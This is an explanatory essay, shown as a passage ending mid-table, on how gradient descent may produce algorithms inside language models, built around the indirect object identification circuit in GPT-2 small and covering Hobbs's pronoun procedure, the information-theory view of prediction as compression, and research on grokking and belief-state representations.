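# How gradient descent finds algorithms in language models, and what they show about understanding users

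## What people specify in a language model and what training fills in

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, without writing in rules of grammar or instructions for working out who did what to whom. Yet researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have found working procedures inside some trained models. They try to recover such procedures from a model's internal numbers, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version.

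In the best-studied case, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as an English speaker would. The model is GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested it on 100,000 such sentences, which they generated from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. They call the task indirect object identification (IOI), since Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S) of "gave". Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score, or logit, for the IO name minus its logit for the S name. The average was 3.56, and a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The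 right name's own probability averaged only 49%, but this doesn't suggest confusion, because "the cashier" or "his sister" would also be good English.

Nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule for sentences like these. Whatever produces the right name came out of training.

### One step of training

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. In training it receives a passage and, at every position, gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The passage itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The loss is the average of minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

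$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the text continues with "Mary" and the model gave that token a probability of 49%, the position adds −ln 0.49, or about 0.71, to the sum. It would have added 0.11 at 90% and 4.6 at 1%. A lower sum is better, and a confident mistake raises it a lot.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing every weight, that is, every adjustable number in the network, by a small amount. To know which way to change a weight, the training program computes a slope: how much the loss would rise if that weight were slightly larger. For the final scores the sum is short enough to do by hand. A token's slope is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if it is the token that came next. With "Mary" at 0.49 the slope is −0.51, so a higher score for "Mary" would lower the loss. With "John" at 0.01 the slope is +0.01, a faint push downward.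 The chain rule of calculus carries these slopes back through the network, layer by layer, until every weight has one. Then each weight $w$ moves a little way downhill,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers pick. The program fetches more text and does it again, many thousands of times over.

This update is the same arithmetic on slopes whether the passage is a story, a recipe or a table of football results, and nothing in it refers to names, subjects or drinks.

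### Who decides what

People choose a language model's architecture, meaning the kinds of parts it has and how they connect. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. People also choose the training text, the loss and the optimiser (the exact rule for turning slopes into weight changes). Training sets the weights, of which GPT-2 small has about 124 million. The weights start as random numbers, so the model at first spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about ln 50,000, or 10.8.

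No one assigns jobs to the attention heads in GPT-2 small. All 144 have the same form, and before training they differ only in their layer and random starting numbers. Wang and colleagues named some of them "Name Mover Heads" based on what they found in the trained model.

The developers' choices still affect what the network learns. Attention makes it easy to copy information from an earlier word to a later one, and a network without attention or something like it might never have become good at this task. The developers also supply a great many examples in the training text, written by people who use names in orderly ways. But they don't specify the procedure the network should use.

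### A procedure that somebody did write

A program for a related problem, finding what a pronoun refers to, provides a comparison. The computational linguist Jerry Hobbs described a procedure for it in a 1976 report and, more briefly, in a 1978 article, "Resolving Pronoun References". It works on parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's grammar with the whole sentence at the top and the words at the bottom. The procedure climbs from the pronoun to the nearest clause or noun phrase above it, then checks the noun phrases to the left of the path it climbed, skipping those that grammar rules out. If none is acceptable, it climbs further. If it reaches the top of the sentence without finding one, it searches the trees of earlier sentences, starting with the most recent, each from the top down and left to right, until it finds an acceptable noun phrase.

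Walker (1989), in *Evaluating Discourse Processing Algorithms*, applies Hobbs's procedure to "Lyn's mom is a gardener. Craige likes her." Starting at "her", the procedure climbs to the top of the second sentence and finds "Craige" on the left. It skips "Craige" because the sentence would use "herself" if Craige liked herself. It then searches the first sentence and picks the highest and leftmost noun phrase, "Lyn's mom", which is the right answer. If the second sentence were "Craige's mom likes her", the procedure would pick Craige, because "Craige" would be one noun phrase deeper. The procedure uses positions in the tree, so it works equally well for names Hobbs never considered.

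Hobbs had to specify the order of the search and the grammatical exclusions, and he also had to make assumptions about the input. Prolo (2006), in *Computational Approaches to Pronoun Resolution*, points out that the input is a parse tree already marked for gender and number. Walker adds that the tree must have every phrase attached in the right place, and that some earlier process must restore omitted words and identify who is speaking. Somebody has to write a further program to satisfy each of these assumptions. For example, in one novel Walker used, a General Motors president says that the papers won't print all "his" language, meaning another man's. The search gets this right only if an earlier process has identified the president as the speaker, which rules him out as the referent of "his".

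Given all that, the procedure does well on edited prose. Walker applied it by hand to the first 100 third-person pronouns in Arthur Hailey's novel *Wheels* and the first 100 in an issue of *Newsweek*, and it was right on 88 and 89 of them, respectively. Hobbs had used both texts while developing the procedure, though, so they were an easier test than new text would be. Walker also tried it on a sample Hobbs hadn't used, five typed dialogues in which an expert helps someone put together a plastic water pump. The procedure found the right referent for only 51 of the 81 uses of "it" in those dialogues.

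In one dialogue the expert spends several turns on a blue cap, says to insert the rubber ring into it, and then says, "Now screw it onto the cylinder." The procedure wrongly takes "it" to mean the rubber ring, which comes first in the previous sentence's tree, although the exchange has been about the cap. Twenty of the thirty errors in the dialogues concern the pump, which both people had in mind throughout and could refer to as "it" at almost any moment. One error can also cause others. In *Wheels*, a Ford executive has eaten breakfast alone, and a housekeeper "had brought a tray to his desk". The procedure takes "his" to be the housekeeper's and then gets the next three pronouns wrong. Walker attributes 22 of the procedure's 53 errors over the three samples to chains of this kind.

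Hobbs knew the procedure was limited and called it naive. ISI's *Prononun Resolution Papers*, a list of Hobbs's publications on the subject, includes a 1977 companion report on 38 examples from published text that the procedure does not handle. Even the simplest supporting rules have exceptions. In the textbook chapter *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn against enforcing agreement in number too strictly, because writers call IBM "they" and English speakers have used "they" for one person for centuries. The "it" in "it is raining" refers to nothing, so any referent a search finds for it will be wrong.

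The chapter also gives a pair of sentences that no change to the tree search could handle correctly. In "The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the council. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated," "they" refers to the demonstrators. The two sentences have the same tree, so a procedure that uses only the tree and the agreement marks must give the same answer for both and get one wrong. Getting both right requires knowledge about councils and demonstrators, which Hobbs's rules for searching a tree do not contain.

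When a hand-written system fails, people can see why, because a programmer wrote down every step. GPT-2 small doesn't need people to supply parse trees or gender labels, and it can process any text they give it, though sometimes badly. But nobody wrote down the steps by which it gets from "John gave a drink to" to "Mary", so anyone who wants to know them has to look for them in the weights.

### The parts of a transformer

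GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. For each token position, it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. At first, this vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then reads the vectors and adds the results of its computation to them. Within each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities.

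An attention head has to settle where to read and what to copy, and it uses separate weights for the two. To settle where to read, it computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets, and the attention adds up to 1. To settle what to copy, the head computes a value from each position, averages the values in proportion to the attention, and adds the result to the current position's stream. In symbols, the head's output at position $t$ is

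$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} \, W_{OV} \, x_s ,$$

where $x_s$ is the vector at position $s$, $A_{ts}$ is the share of attention that position $s$ gets, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. A head that attends to "Mary" and whose $W_{OV}$ turns the vector for a name into a higher score for that same name will push the model towards saying "Mary".

One head can do little alone, but all heads add to the same streams, so a head in a later layer can use what an earlier one wrote. Researchers call this composition. The earlier head's output can change the later head's query, which affects what it matches; its keys, which affect which positions match; or its values, which affect what it copies. On the name task, an early head at the second "John" could attend back to the first and record that the name is a repeat. A later head could copy that record to the final "to", where a third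 head could use it in its query to attend to Mary and ignore John. GPT-2 small's mechanism works roughly this way, with more heads and some odd additions.

### Circuits, and how to test for them

A chain like this is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The term comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. They traced how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand, using their explanation of how the detectors work, and the replacement behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test, because nobody could choose the weights from a vague explanation. The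 circuits Olah and colleagues describe consist of features, meaning neurons or directions in a layer's activity, whereas Wang and colleagues work with whole components such as attention heads.

For language models, researchers rely mostly on three kinds of test.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value to test how the model does without it. The simplest value is zero, but later parts of the model may depend on the component's usual output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name appears in a given position but removes the information that one of the names is repeated.

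Activation patching takes internal values from a model's run on one input and inserts them into its run on another. For example, researchers can take a head's output from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name and insert it into the run on the original sentence. If the answer changes from "Mary" to "John", that output helps decide which name the model gives. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, makes the swap only along chosen routes, so researchers can separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads.

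A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read information from a model's internal values, for instance which name has occurred twice. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

### Algorithm, heuristic, lookup table

Several quite different things inside a network could make it answer "Mary".

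The model could have a lookup table, which stores answers to particular inputs. One entry might give "Mary" as the answer to "Mary, John, John", and another might give "Alice" as the answer to "Alice, Tom, Tom". The table would have no answer for a pair of names it didn't include. With a thousand first names, it would need 999,000 entries to cover every ordered pair of two different names.

The model could use a heuristic, a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs without following the structure of the task. For example, the rule "Answer with the first name in the sentence" gets the Mary and John sentence right whichever two names are substituted, but fails when the opening is changed to "When John and Mary went to the store".

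Or the model could run an algorithm, meaning a procedure whose steps work even on combinations of values the model has not seen before. Wang and colleagues give one that suffices here: find all the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. It works the same way whatever the names are and whatever order they come in.

A high score does not show whether a model uses a lookup table, several heuristics, or a general algorithm. The random names in Wang and colleagues' test make a pure lookup table unlikely, but several heuristics could also score 99% if each handled cases the others missed. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to choose inputs on which they would produce different answers, or examine the model's internals with ablation and patching.

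An algorithm can be completely general and still be the wrong one for the task. In "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", both names occur twice, so the procedure removes both and has nothing left to output. A human reader would easily complete the sentence with "Mary".

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that language models learn algorithms can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

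The weakest claim is that a network can hold an algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights implements that algorithm. A single example proves this, and people can build the example by hand, as Olah and colleagues did when they set the weights of a curve detector.

Saying that gradient descent will find the algorithm is a bigger step. Training starts with 124 million random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, and it has to reach a setting that contains the procedure. A hand-built network gives no evidence about whether this will happen, and a circuit in a trained network shows that it happened once, with one architecture and one body of text. To learn when it will happen, researchers need to train many models under different conditions and examine some of them as they learn.

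Hobbs's procedure is a reason for caution about the boldest claim, that a model with the right algorithm understands what people mean. This algorithm was right on almost nine in ten pronouns in *Newsweek*, but hardly anyone would say that it understood the magazine. In the pump dialogues, the person being instructed had to know which part the expert wanted screwed onto the cylinder, and the procedure wrongly chose the rubber ring.

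## Why the lowest-loss predictor of discourse may have to compute

Hobbs could study English and then choose a procedure for pronouns, but gradient descent works only from the loss, so any reason to expect it to find a procedure has to start with what a low loss requires. The argument is that the best predictions of a text depend on facts such as who has already been named twice. A model can't store those facts in advance for every passage someone might write, so to predict well it has to work them out as it reads. Only the first step, that the best predictions depend on such facts, follows from the loss alone.

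### What the lowest loss fixes

For a given context, let $p(x)$ be the probability that a writer continues with token $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the model's probability for it. Averaged over what writers would do, the loss at that position is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

The first term, the entropy, is the uncertainty in the writing itself, and no model can remove it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative, because $\ln z \le z-1$ for any positive $z$, with equality only at $z=1$. Substituting $z = q(x)/p(x)$ and averaging over $p$ gives $-\mathrm{KL} \le 0$. So the loss reaches its minimum only when $q$ equals $p$.

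Suppose that after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", half of all writers would put "Mary", 30% "the" and 20% "his". The entropy is 1.03 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and a model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.03 nats. A model that gets "the" and "his" right but divides Mary's half equally between "Mary" and "John" has an average loss of 1.38. The difference of 0.35 is the KL divergence, and the model can remove it only by giving that whole half to the right name.

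### A table could score as well

The loss depends only on the model's probabilities, not on how the model produces them. A table listing the true probabilities for every possible context would reach the same minimum loss as an algorithm that computed those probabilities. The loss does not account for the table's size, which would be enormous. GPT-2 small reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so the number of possible full-length contexts has more than 4,800 digits.

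The problem is worse on a fixed training text. A model that memorised the text word for word would have a loss near zero on it, below the entropy and below what any predictor could achieve without memorising. If developers trained a huge model on the same passages indefinitely, memorising them would give the lowest loss.

The argument therefore needs further premises. One is that most text is new to the model. If it sees each passage only once or a few times, its training loss mainly measures how well it predicts passages it has not seen before. Another is that the model's capacity is finite. Many settings of the weights may still predict equally well, so the argument also needs a reason why training would find one that computes.

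### Thirty million sentences or one rule

The name task illustrates the first two premises. A thousand first names make 999,000 ordered pairs. With Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and two possible orders for the names in the opening, those pairs make just under 30 million sentences. Ten possible places and ten possible objects would raise the total to 3 billion, and the rule of removing the repeated name works for all of them.

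At the smaller figure of 30 million sentences, a model with 124 million weights might have room to store every answer, since each is a choice between two names and takes only one bit. The bigger obstacle is that gradient descent can only store an answer to a sentence that occurs in the training text, and nearly all of the 30 million never will.

Getting these sentences right lowers the model's average loss very little. Where one of the two names comes next, a model that splits its probability evenly between them has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a choice like this occurs once in 10,000 tokens, solving it perfectly lowers the average loss by at most 0.00007 nats. But at each such position, the slope of the loss is still −0.5 for the right name's score and +0.5 for the wrong one's. A batch of 500,000 tokens would contain about 50 of these positions, all pushing the model towards whatever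 separates the two names. The model can learn the task as long as that push survives being averaged with everything else in the batch.

### Prediction as compression

Information theory gives a more general reason to prefer the rule. A sender and a receiver who share a predictive model can transmit each token in about $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits, where $q(x)$ is the probability the model assigned to that token. "Mary", at 49%, takes about 1 bit. Lower loss means a shorter message, so a language model is also a compression program.

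A fair comparison of two programs has to include the length of each program, because the receiver needs a copy. By that measure, the table compresses poorly. Knowing which of the two names comes next saves one bit, but storing the answer for one particular sentence takes at least one bit, so a table entry at best breaks even if that sentence occurs only once. A rule has a fixed length and saves one bit at every such choice. A 10,000-bit rule breaks even after 10,000 choices, or 100 million tokens of text if there is one choice per 10,000 tokens.

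In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for short programs into a general theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The method's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the length of that predictor's program. No computer can carry out the method exactly, and even approximations take exponential time.

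The program synthesis hypothesis, which its proponents set out at length in 2026, holds that deep learning does something similar with a feasible amount of computation. On this view, it searches for short programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Supporters cite networks in which researchers have found such parts, including the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied. They also point out that a network that can memorise randomly assigned labels often learns a pattern that carries over to new cases when the labels are real.

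The hypothesis has two large gaps, which its proponents acknowledge. Programs are discrete while weights vary continuously, and nobody has a general definition of which program a given set of weights implements. Nobody can fully explain, either, how gradient descent's small steps could find short programs when direct search is hopeless. A simpler difficulty is that the ordinary training loss counts only the bits needed to encode the message, not the program's length. If gradient descent tends to find short programs, something other than this loss term must explain why.

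### Why training might favour the cheaper solution

One possible source is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In its simplest form it adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ (the norm) measures their overall size and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this penalty to explain a strange observation. Small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition sometimes get every training example right while failing on new ones, and then, after much more training, get the new ones right too. Researchers call this grokking.

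On this account, such a network contains two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that follows a general rule. Higher scores for correct answers reduce the loss but require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The circuit that produces higher scores from the same amount of weight is more efficient and ends up stronger. The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. The general one then takes over because shifting weight to it lowers the total loss, even when every training answer is already right.

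The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it needs more weight to store each new example. The general circuit stays as efficient, since a rule that already gives the right answer needs no change. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from the general rule. With more data, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same scores, but the rule-following networks did not.

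There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient than learning the rule. Surprisingly, this implies that a network which has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a small enough subset of the same data. In experiments, accuracy on new examples did fall sharply below a certain subset size, and that size was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory also predicted. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended up partly right, with neither circuit dominating. These results are good evidence for the theory, since a general appeal to simplicity would not have predicted that a network would unlearn a rule.

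A theorem from 2026 connects the size of the weights to the length of programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considered transformers that apply the same layer over and over and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes a function $f$, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. As $K(f)$ grows,

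$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)} ,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power $p$, and the sign $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, so the network with the smallest norm uses few of them. The logarithm comes from the information in where those weights sit, since picking one place out of $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. With a well-chosen amount of weight decay, then, the best possible setting of the weights compresses the data about as well as the most probable program under Solomonoff's weighting.

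Musat proves this link only for the global optimum, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find. GPT-2 small also isn't a looped network, since each token passes once through 12 different layers.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation either. Varma and colleagues note that grokking also happens without it, though more slowly, and suggest that gradient descent has some other built-in preference with a similar effect. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes runs without weight decay in which the weight norm rose while the network was learning to generalise. However, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports an experiment in which holding the norm at chosen levels determined how long generalisation took. The two findings are compatible if the norm affects how quickly the network generalises but does not have to fall for generalisation to happen.

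It is harder to apply any of this to language models. Varma and colleagues point out that many circuits contribute to each of a language model's predictions and none gets all the training text right on its own, so "efficiency" has no equally clear meaning. A commenter on the online essay *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* similarly argues that grokking experiments differ materially from language-model training, and at most suggest that simple general solutions exist but need many parts to line up.

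### What a good predictor has to keep track of

A different line of theory concerns what information a predictor needs, regardless of how it stores it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov models, which move among unseen states and emit a token at each move. One of its examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats.

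Somebody who starts watching in the middle doesn't know where in the cycle the process is, so each of the three positions has probability 1/3. Then a 1 appears. It was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the first is twice as likely, so the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. If another 1 appears, the pair must have been the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, and the next token is certain to be 0. In general, if $\eta$ is the list of probabilities for the hidden states and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other one, the update after seeing $x$ is

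$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} .$$

The denominator (with $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The list $\eta$ is called a belief state, but the term does not imply belief in the human sense.

The best next-token predictor has to remember more about the history than it needs to predict the next token. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two histories alike would have to guess that later token.

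Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and looked for the belief states inside. One process had three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted. A linear map from the model's 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced the fractal, which disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. For this process, distances between the model's internal states matched distances between true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token.

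Low loss may require a transformer to track the state of the world, but the relevant theorem covers recurrent networks, which can't reread the text and have to carry everything forward in memory. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues (2024) offer the claim for transformers only as a hypothesis that their results support. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the 2024 result more strongly, as showing that a transformer minimising next-token loss must represent the distribution over the whole future. Shai and colleagues tested processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and they did not find the circuit that updates the transformer's representation of the state.

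*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. The whole past itself meets this definition, so a lookup table with a separate row for every history also has belief states, though not compact ones. To make transformers learn belief states, the paper also trains them to predict their own next hidden state.

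Some evidence suggests that transformers tend to learn compact representations even without explicit pressure to do so. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a model without weight decay on a single stream of tokens that combined five independent hidden processes. A joint description of the processes' states varies in 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The model's internal activity shrank to about 10 dimensions during training, though a larger model would have had room for all 242. When the processes weren't fully independent, the model still learned to represent them separately first, which made its predictions somewhat less accurate, and added the missing dimensions later. If this carries over to discourse, a model could separately track who is speaking, what the topic is and who has been mentioned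 twice, without representing every combination.

Real text has no known hidden state to check a model against, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model, about the size of GPT-2 small, on the text alone. A linear probe on the new model's residual stream identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and 12.5% for random guessing.

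Much of that success may not involve tracking over time. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached about 52% on the same documents, so most of the score seems to come from recognising the text's current style. The smaller remaining advantage over the control's score suggests that the model had learned how the hidden variable moves.

### The target and the procedure

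Training selects a language model's weights for predicting the next token, but the steps those weights carry out can be about something else. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point by comparing training to evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction. The essay is answering a common objection that a model trained only to predict the next token does nothing else, so describing it as running algorithms adds nothing. It argues that this objection confuses what training selects for with what the trained model does to achieve it.

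The essay's example is deciding where to break a line of text, which is an actual next-token prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude and found that it represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares such quantities by, in effect, rotating the curves. Claude learned this method even though the training target includes no curves or rotations.

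This argument answers the objection that a model "only predicts tokens", because the training target is a standard for grading outputs and doesn't describe the steps that produce them. For the same reason, the target gives no more reason to expect an algorithm than to rule one out. Next-token training could also produce a lookup table or a thousand crude rules of thumb. The essay goes further and suggests that, at a middle level of description, what goes on inside a model looks like ordinary thinking. That claim needs evidence from inside models, which the argument about levels can't provide.

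### The case for many shallow rules

A more serious objection is that gradient descent may build up a vast collection of shallow rules, each improving some predictions a little, rather than a general procedure. Some researchers expect this because gradient descent changes each weight in whatever direction helps on the current batch. Evolution, by contrast, keeps random changes that help over a whole lifetime, so it can favor a general ability that is useful in many situations.

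The mathematics of slopes gives this view some support. If an algorithm needs two steps, with strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, and its effect on the output is proportional to $w_1 w_2$, then the slope for $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$. When both strengths start at 0.01, increasing either one has a hundredth of the effect it would have if the other were already at its full strength of 1. Varma and colleagues used such a product in a simulation to make the general solution slow to learn. Memorising doesn't have this problem because, as *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* notes, a network can build up memorised answers one change at a time.

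If the model learns a shallow rule first, the algorithm also has less loss left to remove. Suppose the rule picks the right name 90% of the time, and the model gives the rule's pick a probability of 90%. The loss on the name choice falls from 0.69 nats to 0.33, so a perfect algorithm would now reduce the loss by only about half as much as before. The average size of the gradient on the right name's score falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

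The shallow rule could do better than that on the Mary and John sentences. "Ignore the name that came last" gives the right answer in all 30 million without detecting any repetition, because the repeated subject always comes last. It fails on "John went to the store. When John met Mary there, he gave a drink to", where the last name, Mary, is the right answer. According to the argument from compression, training favours the simplest rule that fits the text, which may be the wrong rule if sentences like this one are rare.

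Pope (2022) argues in *Hypothesis* that gradient descent favors general circuits. Training reinforces a circuit that handles one example only when that example comes up, and every other example tends to weaken it. A circuit that handles a thousand examples is reinforced a thousand times as often. On this view, shallow circuits form first because they are easy to build, then gradually merge into more general ones.

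Rohin Shah, who later worked with Varma on circuit efficiency, disputed this as an account of grokking. Shah thought the network has to go straight from memorising to the true rule, because there is no useful partial solution to tasks like modular arithmetic. Shah predicted that once the general solution had begun to form, a higher learning rate would make it form faster. When Pope tested this, raising the rate fiftyfold did make it form faster, but raising it tenfold stopped the network from reaching the general solution at all. Shah accepted that this counted against the prediction, though the results don't clearly support Pope's account either. They disagreed less about ordinary networks, including language models, because Shah thought shallow circuits in those networks probably do combine gradually into more general ones.

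Pope's argument is limited because a circuit can be "general" in Pope's sense, meaning that it gets many training examples right, and still fail on new kinds of example. In the name task, "ignore the name that came last" is general in this sense, and gradient descent would reinforce it as often as the better rule on sentences where the two agree.

A shallow procedure can still be a general algorithm. A transformer with 12 layers can carry out only a limited number of steps per token, but it needs only about three to find a repeated name, mark it and copy the other name, and those steps work for any names. The objection does give reason to doubt that training will find the right short procedure when an easier one gives nearly the same loss.

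### From the best solution to the one training reaches

Training can miss a general rule even when that rule is clearly the better solution. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten training runs on modular arithmetic at each of several weight-decay strengths. No run at 0.001 or 0.01 reached the general solution in the training allowed. Every run from 0.1 to 1.0 did, and runs at 1.0 took about a sixth as long as runs at 0.1. Only three runs reached it at 2.0, and none did at 5.0.

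The method of updating the weights matters too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of turning errors into weight changes on modular addition. Every method fitted the training examples, but only some produced networks that also got new examples right. Those networks all learned the same algorithm, although one change to the method raised the effective number of neurons carrying it out from about 154 to 254, out of 256. So the task seems to have strongly influenced which algorithm the successful networks learned, while the training method helped determine whether a network learned one at all.

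In theory, an algorithm can be the best solution available when text is mostly new, capacity is limited and a short rule covers many cases. Several features of training favour such solutions, but none guarantees that gradient descent will find one, or that the rule it finds will be the one a linguist would choose. Researchers had to examine the internal workings of GPT-2 small to learn which procedure it uses to choose between two names.

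## The circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names

GPT-2 small chooses between the two names by marking the one that has already appeared, steering attention away from it, and copying the other. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The procedure is much like one a programmer might have written, although some of the heads do things no programmer would have asked for.

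### The test sentences

Each of the 15 templates introduces two names joined by "and", then repeats one of them. Thirteen involve one person giving the other an object, as in "Friends John and Mary found a ring at the store. John gave it to". The other two describe an argument and end with "John said to". The names came from a list of 100 English first names, each a single token. Wang and colleagues used every template with the names in both orders, so the repeated name is sometimes the first of the pair and sometimes the second.

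The probability of the right name can change while the logit difference stays the same, because only the probability depends on the other words that could follow. Adding a sentence that mentioned John a third time raised the probability of "Mary" from 49% to 59% but hardly changed the logit difference.

The procedure works for nearly any pair of names on the list, but not equally well, and an average over random names can hide the differences. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm tested all 9 million sentences in which the repeated name comes first, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 1.35% of them. Many of these failures involved particular names. With Lisa as the giver and Katie as the receiver, the average logit difference was 0.02, compared with about 1.8 when Lisa gave things to other people.

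Wang and colleagues took the averages they used for ablation from a second set of sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer.

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend back to the first. They record in the residual stream that this token has occurred before, along with information about where.

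Induction heads reach the same result with an extra step. Earlier in the network, previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went" because the copied information marks it as following an earlier "John".

At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy its record to that position. The record becomes part of the query that the name mover heads use to select where to attend. It makes the first "John" a worse match, so the name mover heads give most of their attention to "Mary", 59% on average. They then copy what they attend to, which raises the score for "Mary".

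The table lists all 26 heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at 0.

| Kind of head | Heads | Acts at | Attends mostly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
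| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
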